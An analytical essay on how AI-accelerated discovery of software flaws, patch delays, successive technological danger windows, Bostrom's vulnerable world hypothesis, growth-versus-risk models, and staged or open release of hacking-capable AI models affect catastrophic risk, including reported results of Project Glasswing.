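A limit on how fast defenders can patch changes the result when AI speeds up both searches. Suppose defenders can find flaws as fast as they like but can fix only 50 a year. With α at 0.05, attackers get about 38 of the 300 flaws before the stock runs out. If AI makes attackers ten times faster and defenders still fix 50 a year, attackers get about 161. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla's optimism, writing that the technology favours defenders, assuming that they can patch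 and deliver the patches quickly.

### Fixes that show attackers where to look

A fix can also help attackers, since comparing the old code with the new often reveals the flaw. Landolt and colleagues include this in their model of a race between attackers and defenders. Defenders have to detect a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to detect the flaw and build an attack, and once a fix has shipped, they can skip detection and work backwards from the fix.

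Suppose, as a simplification, that defenders need three steps to get a fix ready, attackers need two to get an attack ready, and every step takes the same time on average. Attackers then finish first 69% of the time because they have fewer steps. Speeding up every step by the same factor doesn't change the 69%, and it doesn't make users install updates sooner. Landolt and colleagues likewise find that giving both sides the same better model does not help defenders and can leave them worse off.

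GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks on six releases of the browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that a victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that the attack also relied on a previously unknown flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, after eight months of searching with some of the best models available.

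*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has responded by halving the time between major versions and issuing weekly updates. It also keeps some tests secret until the update is out, because a test for an old flaw shows how to trigger it. Next, it plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. A fresh fix would then reveal only one of the two flaws attackers need, and they would have to find the other themselves. Mozilla has not announced a date, and it does not want the scheme to delay fixes.

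These measures weaken Rescorla's objection but do not fully answer it. If a fix reaches nearly everybody within a week, people are exposed only briefly and then protected for years. If it reaches only half of them, the other half may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

### New code written by AI

Mozilla's footnote is a warning about ν, the number of new flaws a year. If AI lets a company write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, ν triples, and so does the yearly harm once the stock of flaws has levelled off. If ν rises from 20 to 60 and α stays at 0.05, defenders would have to raise δ from 0.05 to 0.25 to keep the harm at ten flaws a year.

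Worse, code that nobody understands could also lower δ, because people have to understand a program to fix it safely. The footnote is a prediction, though, and AI could instead write code with fewer flaws than people do, or supply a proof that its code is correct. Security checks before release lower ν directly. According to Antipov, Mozilla now checks changes to Firefox's code to keep out new flaws. If such checks caught nine out of ten new flaws, ν would fall from 20 a year to two.

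### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Some computer weaknesses are in the hardware. The Spectre flaws, which researchers disclosed in 2018, came from the way processors predict which instructions they will need next. Software makers could reduce the danger with changes that often slowed computers down, but the flaws remained in chips already in use until their owners replaced them.

Physical weaknesses can last even longer than those in computers. No engineer can make a city withstand a nuclear explosion or change the physics that makes one possible. If Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal had worked, discovering it would not have given anyone a way to fix the weakness. In the model, δ would be close to zero, and attackers would eventually exploit every such weakness. Governments could only limit who had the means, deter people from using them or spread out the targets.

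The human body has many weaknesses of this kind. The virus that causes COVID-19 enters cells through a protein called ACE2, which also helps to regulate blood pressure, so doctors can't just remove it. A zero-day loses much of its value once defenders have seen it, but a contagious virus can go on infecting anyone who isn't immune. A company that finds a flaw in its browser can often fix it before telling anyone, whereas a laboratory that identifies a pandemic virus may have no vaccine ready when it publishes the genome.

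A vaccine is the closest thing to a software patch, but health workers have to deliver it to billions of people one at a time, and the virus may evolve to evade it. Even a successful vaccine protects only the people who get it, and every newborn starts without it. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after eradicating the disease, so most people alive today would have no protection if the virus returned. Masks and cleaner air work more like a sandbox, because they can block many pathogens even if nobody knows which one is coming.

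## Survival through a series of dangerous technologies

A patch or a vaccine closes one danger window, but research keeps producing new capabilities, some of which will open new windows. Suppose each window carries a 5% risk of a terminal catastrophe before defences catch up. A civilisation's total risk is then about 40% over ten windows and 92% over fifty.

If windows keep coming forever and each carries the same risk, catastrophe is certain in the end, however small that risk is. Survival through an endless series is possible only if the risk shrinks. With r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the risks of successive windows, the chance of surviving them all is

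(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

As long as no single risk is 100%, this product stays above zero if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite, and falls to zero if it isn't.

| Risk in the nth window | Cumulative risk after 10 | After 50 | After all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time, without end | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% divided by n | 14% | 20% | 100% |
| 5%, then half as much each time | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
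| 5% every time, but only 20 windows ever | 40% | 64% | 64% |

When the risk in the nth window is 5% divided by n, the hundredth window carries a risk of only 0.05%, yet the sum of the risks still grows without limit. It grows so slowly that the cumulative risk would take more than half a million windows to reach 50%. Over any period people can plan for, how fast the first few risks fall matters more than whether the sum is finite. A finite number of dangerous technologies also caps the total risk, much as a finite number of flaws does within one program, but nobody knows how many such technologies there are.

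### Several windows open at once

Windows can also overlap. Suppose a new danger arrives every ten years on average, at random times. If each window lasts L years, the average number open at once is L/10, and the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^(−L/10). With five-year windows, that chance is 61%, and an unbroken period with at least one window open lasts 6.5 years on average. With thirty-year windows, the chance falls to 5%, and the average unbroken period lasts about 190 years.

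The hazards of independent windows add up, so their cumulative risk is the same whether or not they overlap. But overlap may force defenders to divide the same people and money between several dangers. Two windows with a 5% risk each carry a combined risk of 9.8%. If dividing these resources makes both windows last twice as long at the same hazard rate, the combined risk rises to 18.5%.

Sotos gives an extreme example in reply to people who think that a defence against any civilisation-ending technology would soon be found. Suppose biology allows a million different attacks, which become possible one after another, and each takes a year to counter. Civilisation would then be in danger for a million years. It would need a hazard rate below 0.7 in a million per year to have an even chance of surviving that long. There may be more than a million such attacks. Influenza A has a genome of about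 14,000 letters, and changing any two of them gives some 880 million variants, although only a tiny fraction would behave differently enough to need a new defence.

The danger lasts so long in this example because each defence stops only one attack. If each stopped a thousand, as cleaner indoor air might, the danger would last a thousand years. Sotos points out, however, that even after a defence is invented, somebody has to notice the attack, identify the agent and perhaps make billions of doses, and leaders have to decide in time to use them.

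### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, but they would have been a black one if, as Bostrom imagines, a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery.

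In that story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy bomb in 1933 and tries to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess correctly.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which exists today, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range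 of motives, including those of the few who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs |
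| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that its users misjudge | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The spread of a dangerous capability matters most when it makes mass destruction easy enough for many actors to carry out. The more harm each attack does, the more difficult it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen able to kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

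The ability to strike first safely becomes dangerous once two actors have it, because fear of the other side could push even an ordinary government to attack. No single actor can cause extreme global warming, so the hazard formula doesn't apply to it.

Nuclear history includes a near-example of the hidden type of risk. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded correctly that it could not. For the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the wrong calculation was the one about lithium rather than the one about the atmosphere.

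### Bostrom's four responses

Bostrom's first response is to restrict technological development. A complete halt would, in his view, itself be an existential catastrophe, but people can avoid especially dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply. They can also try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This order shortens danger windows, but it can't close one if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

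Another response is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, a gap of 0.3 of a power of ten. If each power of ten is equally likely, the chance that the number needed falls in that gap is 10% for a range of three powers and 5% for a range of six.

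This estimate assumes a large supply of willing attackers. If the expected number of successful attacks is far below one, as in most of the earlier examples, halving the number of willing people almost halves the risk. Bostrom thinks screening could help in the first years of a new biological danger, while only specialists in certain laboratories can cause it.

Bostrom puts more weight on extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears around the neck a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

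A system for catching plotters would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 worldwide, would attempt mass destruction, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would accept locking up people in that proportion after a few great cities had been destroyed. Even if the system caught 99.9% of the plotters, eight would still get through. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but probably not eight releases of a virus that kills billions.

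The remaining response is effective global governance. Even if every government watched its own citizens, governments could still attack one another. If only most states watched their citizens, a single laboratory in an unwatched country might still start the final pandemic. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities would require two extreme measures, intrusive policing at home and an authority that could compel every state to take part.

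### The danger of tyranny

The most obvious objection is that these powers could themselves ruin the future. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance would help despots prevent rebellions and would let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who know that everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything unusual. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, no other country would be left to show that life could be better. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

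The risk of tyranny worth accepting from surveillance depends on how much danger the surveillance removes. If it cut the risk of devastation in each of ten future windows from 5% to 1%, the chance of surviving all ten would rise from 60% to 90%. Surveillance would then be worth up to a 34% chance of permanent tyranny, assuming that tyranny is as bad as devastation. If it cut the risk per window from 0.5% to 0.1%, the limit would be about 4%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and a government that wanted the powers for other reasons would gain by exaggerating the danger.

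More control at home may also increase the danger of war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations.

Bostrom doubts there would be time to build such a system after a black ball appears. The warning might come only days before the first attack, while a surveillance system would take years to build and a treaty could take decades. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat and would have saved trillions of dollars by getting rid of most of their weapons, but they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. But whoever later took power would only need to switch it on.

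### The time of perils

Civilisation would not need such drastic measures forever if the danger were temporary. One view is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has become powerful enough to destroy civilisation but has not yet made it safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) credits the best-known statement of this view to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have emphasised what it implies for the long-term future.

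The claim greatly affects how much it is worth doing now to reduce risk. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all risk from the present century would raise that average to five, a gain of only one century, because the same danger would return in the next. But if the risk is 20% this century and zero afterwards, removing it would produce an expected gain of a fifth of humanity's entire future.

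Trammell and Aschenbrenner report the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that supporters of the claim have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. They also concede that if technology has raised the risk until now, expecting a reversal may seem naive. Humanity can have a long future only if the risk falls. This is a reason to hope for a decline, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

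Forecasts offer weak evidence. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimated the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, assuming that no other upheaval comes first. He based the estimate on a tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters (people with a good record at short-term prediction) and 14 biosecurity experts answered questions about catastrophes.

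| Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

Both groups expected the risk to rise and then fall. But the changes are mostly small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and the questions only cover the period up to 2100. Superforecasters expected a barely noticeable fall, whereas a long future would require the hazard to keep falling towards zero.

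### How faster growth could lower the risk

People who accept that technology is dangerous often conclude that it should advance more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower progress would usually make long-term survival less likely. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

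where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. If technology advances twice as fast, civilisation spends half as long at each level and accumulates half as much risk there.

Suppose a dangerous stage will begin in 40 years and last for 100, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, and that complete safety follows. The cumulative risk is 39%. If technology advanced twice as fast from today, the stage would last only 50 years and the risk would fall to 22%. Somebody who cared only about the next 50 years would still prefer slower progress, because faster progress would start the dangerous stage in 20 years instead of 40 and raise the risk within those 50 years from 4.9% to 13.9%.

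Stagnation is not safe in this model, because a constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

If more advanced technology never brings the hazard close to zero, catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances. Acceleration then can't reduce the chance of surviving forever, but it could make the catastrophe happen sooner, which would matter a great deal to everyone who would otherwise have lived in the meantime.

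### Why a richer society might be safer

The simple model gives no reason to think that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one in a second model, in which a government can give up some consumption for safety. Consumption is

C = Ax

where x, between 0 and 1, is the share of possible consumption that the government allows. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

with δ̄ a constant, β greater than α, α greater than 0 and β greater than 1. More advanced technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it.

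With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology while x stays the same doubles both consumption and the hazard. If the government halves x as technology doubles, consumption stays the same and the hazard falls by half. In general, safety can improve without reducing consumption because β is greater than α. With these values, the hazard falls even while consumption grows, as long as consumption grows less than half as fast as technology.

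A poor society has little reason to make this choice, because it needs the extra consumption. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The government therefore tolerates new risks at first and later spends heavily to reduce them. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It resembles economic models in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. If the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, the cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation may survive indefinitely.

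In this model, faster growth brings forward the time when society is rich enough to pay for safety. The prospect of the better future it brings also gives the government a reason to be more careful now. The argument works for any discount rate, even if the government cares little about distant generations.

### Where the growth argument breaks down

The simple model assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counter-example in which the hazard is A × x, and x now stands for safety measures that improve at a fixed pace, whatever happens to the rest of technology:

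x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 13.5%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. The danger is the same as when diffusion speeds up but adaptation doesn't. If hospitals, courts and treaties change at a pace that doesn't depend on research, faster research leaves them further behind.

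The benefit of speed also disappears for step risks, which don't depend on how long a transition takes. Each window in the first table carries a step risk of 5%, however quickly the next one follows. With such risks, stopping would be safer than continuing, because civilisation would never face the later dangers.

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that the argument from wealth can fail when countries are rivals. Countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A single government that weighs consumption against safety has no such fear. The Cold War supports the objection, since two countries that were rich by historical standards built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

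A catastrophe may also be impossible to avoid if a larger economy makes one much more likely and the returns to safety research diminish quickly, as Aschenbrenner allowed in an early draft. In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a participant suggests reducing the area under the hazard curve without faster growth, by spending a larger share of resources on safety. This would lower the peak of the curve instead of getting past it sooner.

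In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach a more qualified conclusion, that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growing more slowly than that would reduce both consumption and safety. Growth can still be too fast, and we can't tell whether the world is above or below the safest rate without knowing how the hazard responds to technology and policy.

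### What a year of science is worth

Clancy weighs the benefits of science against its dangers by asking whether a one-year pause in science would do more good than harm. He expects scientific progress to let many more people engineer dangerous viruses, perhaps from about 2038, and the pause would delay that danger by a year.

He starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. An extra year of science exposes the child to an additional risk of death, d, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never live. The cost is therefore 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive so late that only the grandchild enjoys them. They amount to about 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare from higher income and 0.26% from longer life. Costs and benefits are equal when

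2d = 0.125% + 0.26%

so science is worth continuing if d is below about 0.2%.

The full model covers the whole population over centuries. Clancy assumes that research takes 20 years to produce new technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, but that a new danger can affect everybody at once. With a one-year pause, the world would eventually lose a quarter of one year's technological growth and a little over half of one year's progress in health. Clancy gives later benefits less weight because he also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, most likely transformative AI, will change the world so much that past trends no longer apply.

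In his preferred version, a dollar spent on science has these values, where 1 is the value of giving the dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast of the danger | Added yearly risk of death | Value of a dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No added danger | 0% | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even point | 0.13% | 0 |

Engineered pandemics would have to kill about as many people every year as COVID-19 did in 2021 to cancel out the benefits of science. Even the experts expected less than a third of that many deaths.

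This result depends heavily on the assumed 2% yearly chance of upheaval. At 2%, past trends have a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive and a 74% chance of lasting the 15 years until the danger begins. At 5%, the first chance falls to 2%, while the second falls proportionally much less, to 46%. By a rough calculation, the break-even risk would then drop from 0.13% to about 0.02%, below the experts' forecast. An upheaval that also spread the benefits faster would instead push the break-even risk up.

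### When extinction enters the calculation

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. Clancy derived an added extinction risk of 0.00016% a year from the superforecasters' answers and 0.023%, more than 140 times as high, from the experts'. He measures the value of the future after the present era in years of the world's current welfare. A pause is worthwhile only if that future is worth more than about 19,000 such years using the superforecasters' figure, or 95 using the experts'.

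Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and apparently only one took place. This is weak evidence that the experts overestimated the risk, since an average of 2.75 would still produce one attack or none about 24% of the time.

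Even if the experts are right, faster science might not increase the risk of extinction. The crucial discoveries may already be published, so a pause would be too late. Researchers might also find protection sooner, as they did with COVID-19, when about 5% of new academic papers were about the disease within months of its appearance. Clancy gives each possibility a 50% chance, which leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

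Even a 6% chance could be enough to make the risks of faster science outweigh its benefits. Averaged over all the possibilities, the experts' extinction risk is about 0.0014% for each year by which science brings the danger forward. In Clancy's model, that would outweigh the benefits if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of current welfare. The possibility that faster science shortens the dangerous period would offset some or all of this risk. Clancy declines to make such a calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

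He recommends instead that governments and funders speed up most science and reduce the risk of catastrophe through separate measures aimed at the dangerous parts. Economists give similar advice on climate change when they favour both economic growth and subsidies for clean energy. This approach works only if governments can separate the dangerous research from the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in 1955 because he thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to keep them apart for more than a few years.

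## Restricting, staging or opening access

A company that trains an AI model with dangerous skills can decide, at least for a while, who else gets them. It can keep the model on its own computers and choose its customers, publish the weights for anyone to download, or give the model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely, which is called defender-first release. The choice affects when attackers get the capability and when defenders have used it to protect themselves. Delaying attackers by a year helps little if defenders don't use that time to protect themselves, and it can backfire if defenders have to wait longer than attackers do.

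### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the access decision with three groups. If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute (another route to a comparable capability). Opportunistic attackers use a model only if it is easy to get. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and networks, may also have to look for a substitute.

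Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. In his example, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. The chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), so after one year it is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

If an adversary has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. It might steal the weights, train its own model on the original's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's open model. Suppose theft accounts for 0.25 of the combined rate of 0.95 a year. Perfect security against theft would then lengthen the adversary's average wait from 1.05 to 1.43 years, a gain of four and a half months. But if rivals' open models arrived so often that the other routes had a combined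 rate of 3 a year, the same security would add only nine days.

Commey adds up the time each group spends with the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. If the developer withholds the weights, each group gets a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time it would have had from immediate publication, which is 73% for the adversaries and 67% for the defenders. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever the adversaries' λ is higher.

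This alone does not justify publishing the weights. After one year, publication would have raised the adversaries' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. It would have raised opportunistic attackers' chance by nearly 100 points, because they would almost never have found a substitute.

The rates are invented, because nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The model also treats the two searches as independent, although a rival's open AI model reaches both groups on the same day. If most of both groups would get their substitute that way, withholding favours neither, and any advantage depends on how quickly each puts the rival's model to use.

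### When open release beats control

In the example, adversaries would get 73% of their discounted time with the capability even if the developer withheld it, so withholding prevents only 27% of the harm they could do. Let Z be the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let B be the value of everything else that publication changes: stronger defenders and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the lasting cost of weights that nobody can recall. In a simple version of Commey's model, publication is better than control when

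B/Z > ρ/(λ + ρ)

where λ is the adversaries' rate. If they would need ten years on average to find a substitute, B has to be at least 78% of Z. At 1.05 years it has to be 27%, and at three months only 8%.

Solving for λ gives the threshold above which publication wins:

λ* = ρ(Z/B − 1)

If B is half of Z, the threshold is 0.35 a year, below the example's 0.95, so publication is better. If B is a quarter of Z, the threshold is 1.05, just above 0.95, so control is better.

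If opportunistic misuse outweighs the help to defenders, B is negative and there is no threshold, because control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. This seems likely for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, since some opportunists would want mass death and defenders would need years to use the same model to produce vaccines and cleaner air. For a model that finds flaws in software, B could easily be positive.

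### Whether a head start is long enough

Suppose selected defenders get the model today and everybody else gets it after τ years. Commey counts the head start as real only if the defenders have protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries. The second is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before the window closes.

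| Defenders' average time to finish | Adversaries' average wait | 3-month window | 1-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 34% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

The first row uses Commey's example, and the last illustrates his warning that a long window can be almost worthless. In the second row, adversaries wait about as long as recent open models have lagged behind closed ones on hacking tests. Extending the window from three months to a year adds 11 percentage points there, while having defenders finish in two weeks would add 56 even with the three-month window.

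### How the four policies compare

Commey distinguishes open release with safeguards from open release without them. Adversaries can remove the safeguards, but many casual users won't bother, so the safeguards may still prevent some misuse. They also hinder legitimate security work. His full model scores four policies by benefits minus harms, in arbitrary units. He varied 13 of its inputs, including both acquisition rates, in 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy scored highest.

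| Policy | Score in the example | Best policy, standard ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are not probabilities. Widening the ranges alone raised the share for controlled access from 18% to 32%. The best window in the example lasts 1.72 years, but Commey advises against reading this as a recommendation because he capped windows at two years.

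The results are mainly useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. Adversaries' speed relative to defenders mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations where adversaries were slowest and in 12.9% of those where they were fastest. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore ask how many new attackers they would enable, as well as how soon a rival will publish something similar.

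### Why the gap matters more than the level

The idea of a limited head start comes from software security. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled a coordinator who learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret while the software maker works on a fix. Immediate publication exposes users to attack, but unlimited secrecy removes the pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, so the best deadline lies in between. The industry settled on a deadline of about 90 days.

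Landolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole AI models. In their game, a laboratory first decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then race over a few flaws, each attempting one step a week. As before, the defender has more steps to complete.

If an attempt at a step succeeds with probability κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview imply these average times for a single flaw, ignoring attackers who work backwards from a published fix:

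| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks to ship a fix | Weeks to build an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Defenders only | 10.2 | 11.7 |

The better model speeds up both sides but helps the attacker more. Defenders finish first on average only when they alone have the model, and even then users need another nine weeks to install the fix everywhere.

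The full game gives the same result. When both sides moved from the much older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender's overall result barely changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview but the attacker was held back at Opus 4.6, attacks fell by about a quarter. For the release of Mythos Preview, the defender's best head start in the game was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one.

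Landolt and colleagues found that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of random variations in the success rates. But those rates are guesses made from test results by five AI personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. The best length also depends on how much the laboratory loses from each week of delay, and there are no public data on that.

More seriously, the game assumes that attackers cannot get a comparable model until the laboratory releases its own. But the open model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test after about four months, well short of 24 weeks. Commey's model includes such substitutes but describes the defenders' work with a single rate. A laboratory planning a head start would need to consider both substitute models and the details of the defenders' work.

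### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and began Project Glasswing, the largest trial of defender-first release so far. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and over 40 other organisations so they could look for flaws in important software. The company expected similar models to reach less careful actors soon.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

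Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and fixes lagged far behind discoveries. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these, of which about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had checked, and the maintainers had fixed 75. A typical fix took two weeks, but too few people were available to write fixes, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

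Anthropic expected many more fixes within the usual 90 days, but they don't seem to have come. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

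The count from VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, appears to cover only Anthropic's record of open-source findings. If so, it leaves out the hundreds of flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox and those that other partners fixed in their own products. Companies can move much faster on code they control. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with around 100 a month the year before, though not all of the 5,100 came from Glasswing.

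The head start therefore seems to have helped large software companies much more than volunteers. In Commey's terms, μ was high for the companies and very low for the volunteers, and access to a better model did little to change that.

Outsiders can't easily check how much safer Project Glasswing made anyone. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic would not release the details, and he disputed that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic says publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users at risk. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about Glasswing's effect because attackers exploit very few published flaws of any kind.

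Secrecy also protects an unfixed flaw only until somebody else finds it. According to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen researchers independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### Gold Eagle and other clearinghouses

More searching also produces more duplicate reports. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in May that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because so many people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. By August the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was receiving about 70 security messages a month, up from nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

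On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect such reports, check and rank them, and pass them to the people who can act on them. That could save maintainers a lot of sorting. But somebody still has to write and install the fixes, and the announcement included no figures on how many flaws the programme had fixed or how long the fixes took.

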